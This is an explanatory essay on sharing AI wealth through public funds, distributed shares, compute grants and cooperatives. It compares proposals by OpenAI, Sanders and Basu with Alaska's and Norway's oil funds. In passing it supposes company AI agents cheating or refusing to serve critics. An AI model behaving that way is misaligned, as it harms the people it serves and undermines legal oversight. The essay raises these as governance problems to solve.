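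He thought the majority would vote to change this rather than let a few hereditary owners rule them. The US government could use corporate taxes to top up Social Security, the public pension, and gradually lower the retirement age to birth.

In Moravec's account, people would control software-run companies through law, so they would not need to own them. Voters would set the taxes, and the state could fine or dissolve a company that misbehaved. The law would require developers to build legal rules into each company's software, so that the software would not be inclined to cheat. He saw no reason to give robots the vote, and he expected voters' main job to be protecting their pensions.

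The scheme therefore depends almost entirely on elections. In Moravec's account, people would also have some leverage as customers, since companies would have to sell them things to earn the money for taxes. But most customers would be spending pensions funded by those taxes, so if a government stopped the pensions, people would lose this leverage too.

### What companies, politicians and economists have proposed

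Most recent proposals add ownership to the taxes Moravec proposed. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposed a public wealth fund, a pool of investments that a state owns on behalf of its citizens. The Decoder reports that the fund would pay its returns directly to citizens, and that OpenAI also suggested higher taxes on top earners' capital gains. By July, OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the American government a 5% stake in the company (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*).

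In *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, Hill and Menke estimate that a 5% stake in six leading companies would be worth about $800 billion. If the government sold a tenth of the shares each year while their price rose by 10% a year, it would raise about $1.4 trillion over ten years. This would average about $410 a year for each of 340 million Americans, but the payments would stop after the tenth year. If the government kept the shares and spent 5% of their value each year, the first payment would be only about $120, but the payments could continue indefinitely. Hill and Menke prefer a permanent fund for this reason.

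A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would give the public a much larger stake. It would make each large AI company hand over half its stock in a one-time tax, creating a fund of nearly $7 trillion, according to AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026). The fund would pay out 5% a year, or just over $1,000 per American. A seven-person commission would use the fund's voting shares to block decisions it thought would hurt the public. Sanders told AP that the public would lose no money even if the AI boom collapsed. Taxpayers would not have paid for the shares, but if the shares lost half their value, the annual payments would also halve.

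President Trump has also expressed interest in public stakes, but according to Stan's *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (2026), no legal mechanism existed in June for giving Americans shares in AI companies. In Britain, the MP Liam Byrne has proposed a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026).

In *Why a universal basic income is not enough*, the economist Kaushik Basu argues that a basic income can end poverty while the gap between the richest and everyone else keeps growing, so he proposes a "universal basic share" of profits. Suppose automated companies make a yearly profit of $20,000 per citizen and the state pays everyone $10,000 a year. If profits grow by 10% a year and the payment stays the same, it falls from half of profits to about 7% in 20 years. If citizens were instead entitled to half of the profits, each would by then receive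 about $67,000 a year. But Basu acknowledges that a country that introduced such a share alone could drive investors abroad.

### What a 30% stake would give citizens

Suppose a country of 300 million people has a public fund that owns 30% of every company. If the country's AI companies pay their shareholders $500 billion a year, the fund receives $150 billion of that, or $500 per person.

| What the fund holds | What each citizen gets a year | Who votes on company decisions |
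|---|---|---|
| Voting shares, with a fixed rule that it must pay out all dividends | $500 | The fund's managers cast 30% of the votes |
| Non-voting shares, with the same rule | $500 | Other shareholders cast all the votes |
| Either kind of share, with parliament setting the payment each year | Whatever parliament decides, perhaps $500, $250 or nothing | It depends on the kind of share |

A fund's control over the companies depends on whether its shares carry votes, while the payment rule determines how secure the income is. If a company's agents start refusing to serve its critics, a fund with non-voting shares can still collect its money but must rely on the law to stop them. Parliament could ban such refusals whether or not the fund existed.

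Even voting shares give limited control. If each share has one vote, the fund, with 30% of the shares, would need support from about 29% of the other shares to win a vote. Founders of technology companies often hold shares with extra votes. If the founders own 10% of a company and each of their shares has ten votes, they cast about 53% of the votes. The fund casts about 16%, though it still receives 30% of the dividends.

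Citizens also control the fund's votes only indirectly. They elect politicians, who appoint the fund's managers, who vote for directors, who supervise the executives in charge of the agents. The fund could let each citizen direct a small part of its vote. But if only 5% of people gave instructions, the managers would decide how to cast the other 95%.

The American government already owns a stake that has brought financial gain without much control. It bought 9.9% of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion in 2025 and received no seat on the board, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. The stake was later worth roughly $41 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. That gain gives the public no influence over what Intel makes.

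### Shares, computing time and cooperatives

A government could instead give the shares to citizens in their own names. In the example above, if the companies are worth $10 trillion, each person would get shares worth $10,000. A later government would find it harder to take shares from 300 million named owners than to cut one budget item. But people who need money quickly will sell. If 5% of the remaining owners sold all their shares each year, half would have none left after about 13.5 years. Russia gave nearly every citizen a privatisation voucher in the early 1990s. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and a small number of insiders gained much of the country's industry. A ban on selling would prevent this but also stop people from using this wealth in an emergency.

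Another idea is to give everyone computing time, which they could rent out, donate or use to run their own agents. This would let people use AI as well as earn income from it. A tenant could have an agent check a lease, and a charity could pool its members' computing time to examine thousands of loan refusals. OpenAI's proposals point in this direction, since The Decoder reports that they treat access to AI as being as basic as literacy or electricity.

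Existing schemes are much narrower. An American platform called National Compute offers researchers $100 million in computing credits and is meant to combine 2 gigawatts of capacity by 2030, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic и AMD вложат более $1 млрд в научную программу Трампа* (2026). If Americans shared that capacity equally, each would get about 6 watts, enough to run a 1,000-watt AI chip for eight to nine minutes a day. The companies that own the data centres could still decide what people may use their computing time for, unless the law limited the companies' power to refuse.

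A cooperative would give its members both income and control. Suppose 10,000 taxi drivers jointly own a fleet of self-driving cars run by AI agents. They share the profit and elect the board that instructs the agents, with one vote each regardless of how much they invested. They can replace the board if the agents treat passengers badly.

Cooperatives find it hard to raise large sums because outside investors cannot buy votes. If 100,000 members each contributed $1,000, they would have $100 million, a hundredth of the cost of a $10 billion training run. A cooperative could more realistically run an open model trained by someone else. The cooperative would also protect only its members, so a driver who could not join would lose work to its fleet and receive nothing in return.

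Finally, the state could own data centres and models, as many cities own their water supply. A public agency could then set prices, guarantee access and switch off agents that broke the law. Citizens would have more control than through a minority stake, as long as elected politicians controlled the agency and courts could review its decisions. If neither condition held, a few officials could control most of the country's AI.

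### What happened to Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid residents a dividend from its oil wealth since 1982, so it offers the best evidence of how secure such payments are. Voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of certain oil and mineral revenues into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The state can invest the money it puts into the fund but cannot spend it without another constitutional amendment.

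An ordinary law sets the formula for the dividend. The state adds up the fund's income over five years and takes 21% of the total, slightly more than an average year's income. It divides half of that amount equally among eligible residents as dividends. If the fund earned $3 billion in each of the five years, $1.575 billion would go to dividends, and 600,000 eligible residents would get $2,625 each.

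In 2016 the legislature set aside an estimated $1.362 billion under this formula. Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it, and each resident received $1,022. According to AP (2017), he said the cut was necessary to protect future dividends. A state senator and two former legislators sued, arguing that the law required the state to pay the full amount automatically.

The plaintiffs in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* lost in 2017. Alaska's constitution forbids the legislature from reserving revenue for a particular purpose in advance, because its drafters wanted politicians to weigh all spending each year. Winfree (2017) explained that the 1976 amendment exempted money going into the Permanent Fund, but not the income coming out of it. The dividend therefore "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs".

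That competition has continued. The governor proposed about $3,600 per person for 2026, according to KTOO's *Hey Alaskans, it's time to file for your PFD* (2026). The House voted for about $1,500, and residents received $1,000 plus $200 for energy costs (*Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief*, 2026). The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, but it bought roughly three times as much.

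The fund itself has done well. It was worth $91.9 billion in October 2026, or about $153,000 for each person who received the dividend, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). The fund sent $3.8 billion to the state budget, about two thirds of the revenue that legislators could spend freely. The 2026 payments cost roughly a fifth of that amount.

Legislators have a serious argument for keeping the rest. In KTOO's *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices* (2026), Senator Bert Stedman asks whether people want schools for their children or large cheques, while some school buildings are falling apart. The Senate's president adds that without the fund's money, residents would have to pay an income or sales tax. But economists told KTOO that cutting the dividend works like a tax that falls most heavily on the poor.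 A $1,000 cut is 5% of a $20,000 annual income and 0.5% of a $200,000 one.

Alaska's experience partly supports both sides of the debate about AI dividends. The state has paid residents a dividend from its fund for more than four decades, and politicians still argue about how large it should be, not whether to pay it. But although the constitution protected the fund, it did not protect the income people received from it. Residents' claim on the fund also gave them no direct say in how it invested.

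### How Norway's fund differs

Norway's fund is worth about $2.3 trillion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders pushes for 50% public ownership of American AI companies*. That is roughly $400,000 per Norwegian. The central bank manages the investments, and parliament spends part of the returns on public services, under a guideline of about 3% of the fund a year, or about $12,000 per person. Citizens receive no direct payments from the fund. Hill and Menke report that it contributes more to the budget than the country's oil earnings do.

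Like Alaskans, Norwegians depend on elected politicians to spend the money well. Norwegians receive no individual payment, so they would not see a smaller cheque if the government redirected the money, but they would still notice worse hospitals or higher taxes.

Norway's fund votes at shareholder meetings, though it usually owns a small part of each company. In 2025 it voted against Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla, but the package passed. The fund invests only outside Norway, so the government does not use it to own the companies it regulates at home. An American AI fund could not follow this rule, because its purpose would be to own American companies.

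In *Silicon Valley Socialism* (2026), the blogger Cameron argues that Alaska's and Norway's oil funds aren't a good model for AI because AI companies are too different from oil. One important difference is that Alaska and Norway already had a legal claim to the oil revenue, whereas Sanders would take stock from private owners. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Would Give US Public 'Direct Ownership Stake'*, Sanders replies that AI is also built on a public resource, the accumulated knowledge and work of humanity.

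### Whether a public fund would concentrate power

Supporters of broad ownership expect it to protect democracy as well as incomes. Basu argues that extreme wealth already gives a few technology owners unprecedented political influence. People with a secure income can also afford to organise. If 1% of the 300 million citizens in the example each gave $50 of their $500 to a campaign, they would raise $150 million. That is more than the initial commitments to Leading the Future, the AI industry's largest super PAC. But each citizen would still be tempted to let others pay, and in Acemoglu and Robinson's model this temptation keeps citizens passive.

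A fund large enough to restrain AI companies would also be worth taking over. Under Sanders's bill, the president would nominate the fund's seven commissioners and the Senate would confirm them. Because the fund would hold half the shares in every leading AI company, the commissioners would need only a little support from other shareholders to win most votes. A president who appointed loyal commissioners could influence all the companies at once, which would make it easier to prepare the kind of coup that Davidson and his co-authors describe.

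Long, staggered terms would reduce this risk. If one of the seven seats became vacant every two years, a president would normally fill only two in a four-year term and would need about eight years to appoint a majority. This works only if presidents cannot dismiss commissioners who disagree with them.

Shared ownership could also make governments less willing to regulate AI. If a safety rule cut the companies' value by 10%, a $7 trillion fund would lose $700 billion and each American's yearly payment would fall by about $100, so voters might oppose the rule too. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman suggests that AI companies may welcome a government stake as insurance against regulation. Non-voting shares would not remove this conflict, because the government would still want the companies to be profitable.

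### Which designs answer which objections

Critics also doubt that owners would use their control. Shareholders may vote on 20 questions a year, while a company's agents make millions of decisions a day. The fund's managers might ask an AI system to read the company's reports and recommend how to vote, and that system might run on the company's own model. Voting shares would help more if the law gave the fund access to the agents' records and required it to employ people who could check them.

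| Objection | What would help | What would remain unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| A later government could cut the payments | A payment formula in the constitution, or shares in citizens' own names | Judges and officials would still have to enforce people's rights |
| People could sell their shares | A ban on selling | People could not use the wealth in an emergency |
| Owners could leave decisions to machines | Voting shares, access to records and human inspectors | Inspectors might rely on the same AI or fail to understand it |
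| The fund could concentrate power | Several independent funds, or non-voting shares | The public would have less influence over the companies |

These remedies can work against each other. Ten funds that each own 3% of a company are harder for a president to control than one fund that owns 30%, but they are less likely to act together against the company's founders. A constitutional formula protects the dividend from a governor like Walker, but it stops legislators from moving the money to schools.

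Every design for spreading ownership also assumes that the state will keep enforcing people's claims, even if it no longer needs their work or fears their protests. Shares are worth little if the police and courts ignore them. Ownership could help people defend democracy while it lasts, but it cannot replace independent courts and elections that can remove a government.

A national fund would also do little for people in other countries. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, ordered a study of an AI wealth fund in November 2026, according to Anews' *Malaysia considers AI wealth fund to share economic gains with citizens* (2026). His government cannot take stock from American companies as Sanders proposes, but it can set conditions when they invest. Anwar cited Google's $15 billion investment, under which the company had to put about $146 million, or 1% of the total, into water infrastructure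 and provide AI training for 1,000 young Malaysians. These conditions give Malaysians no share of Google's future profits and no vote on what its agents do.
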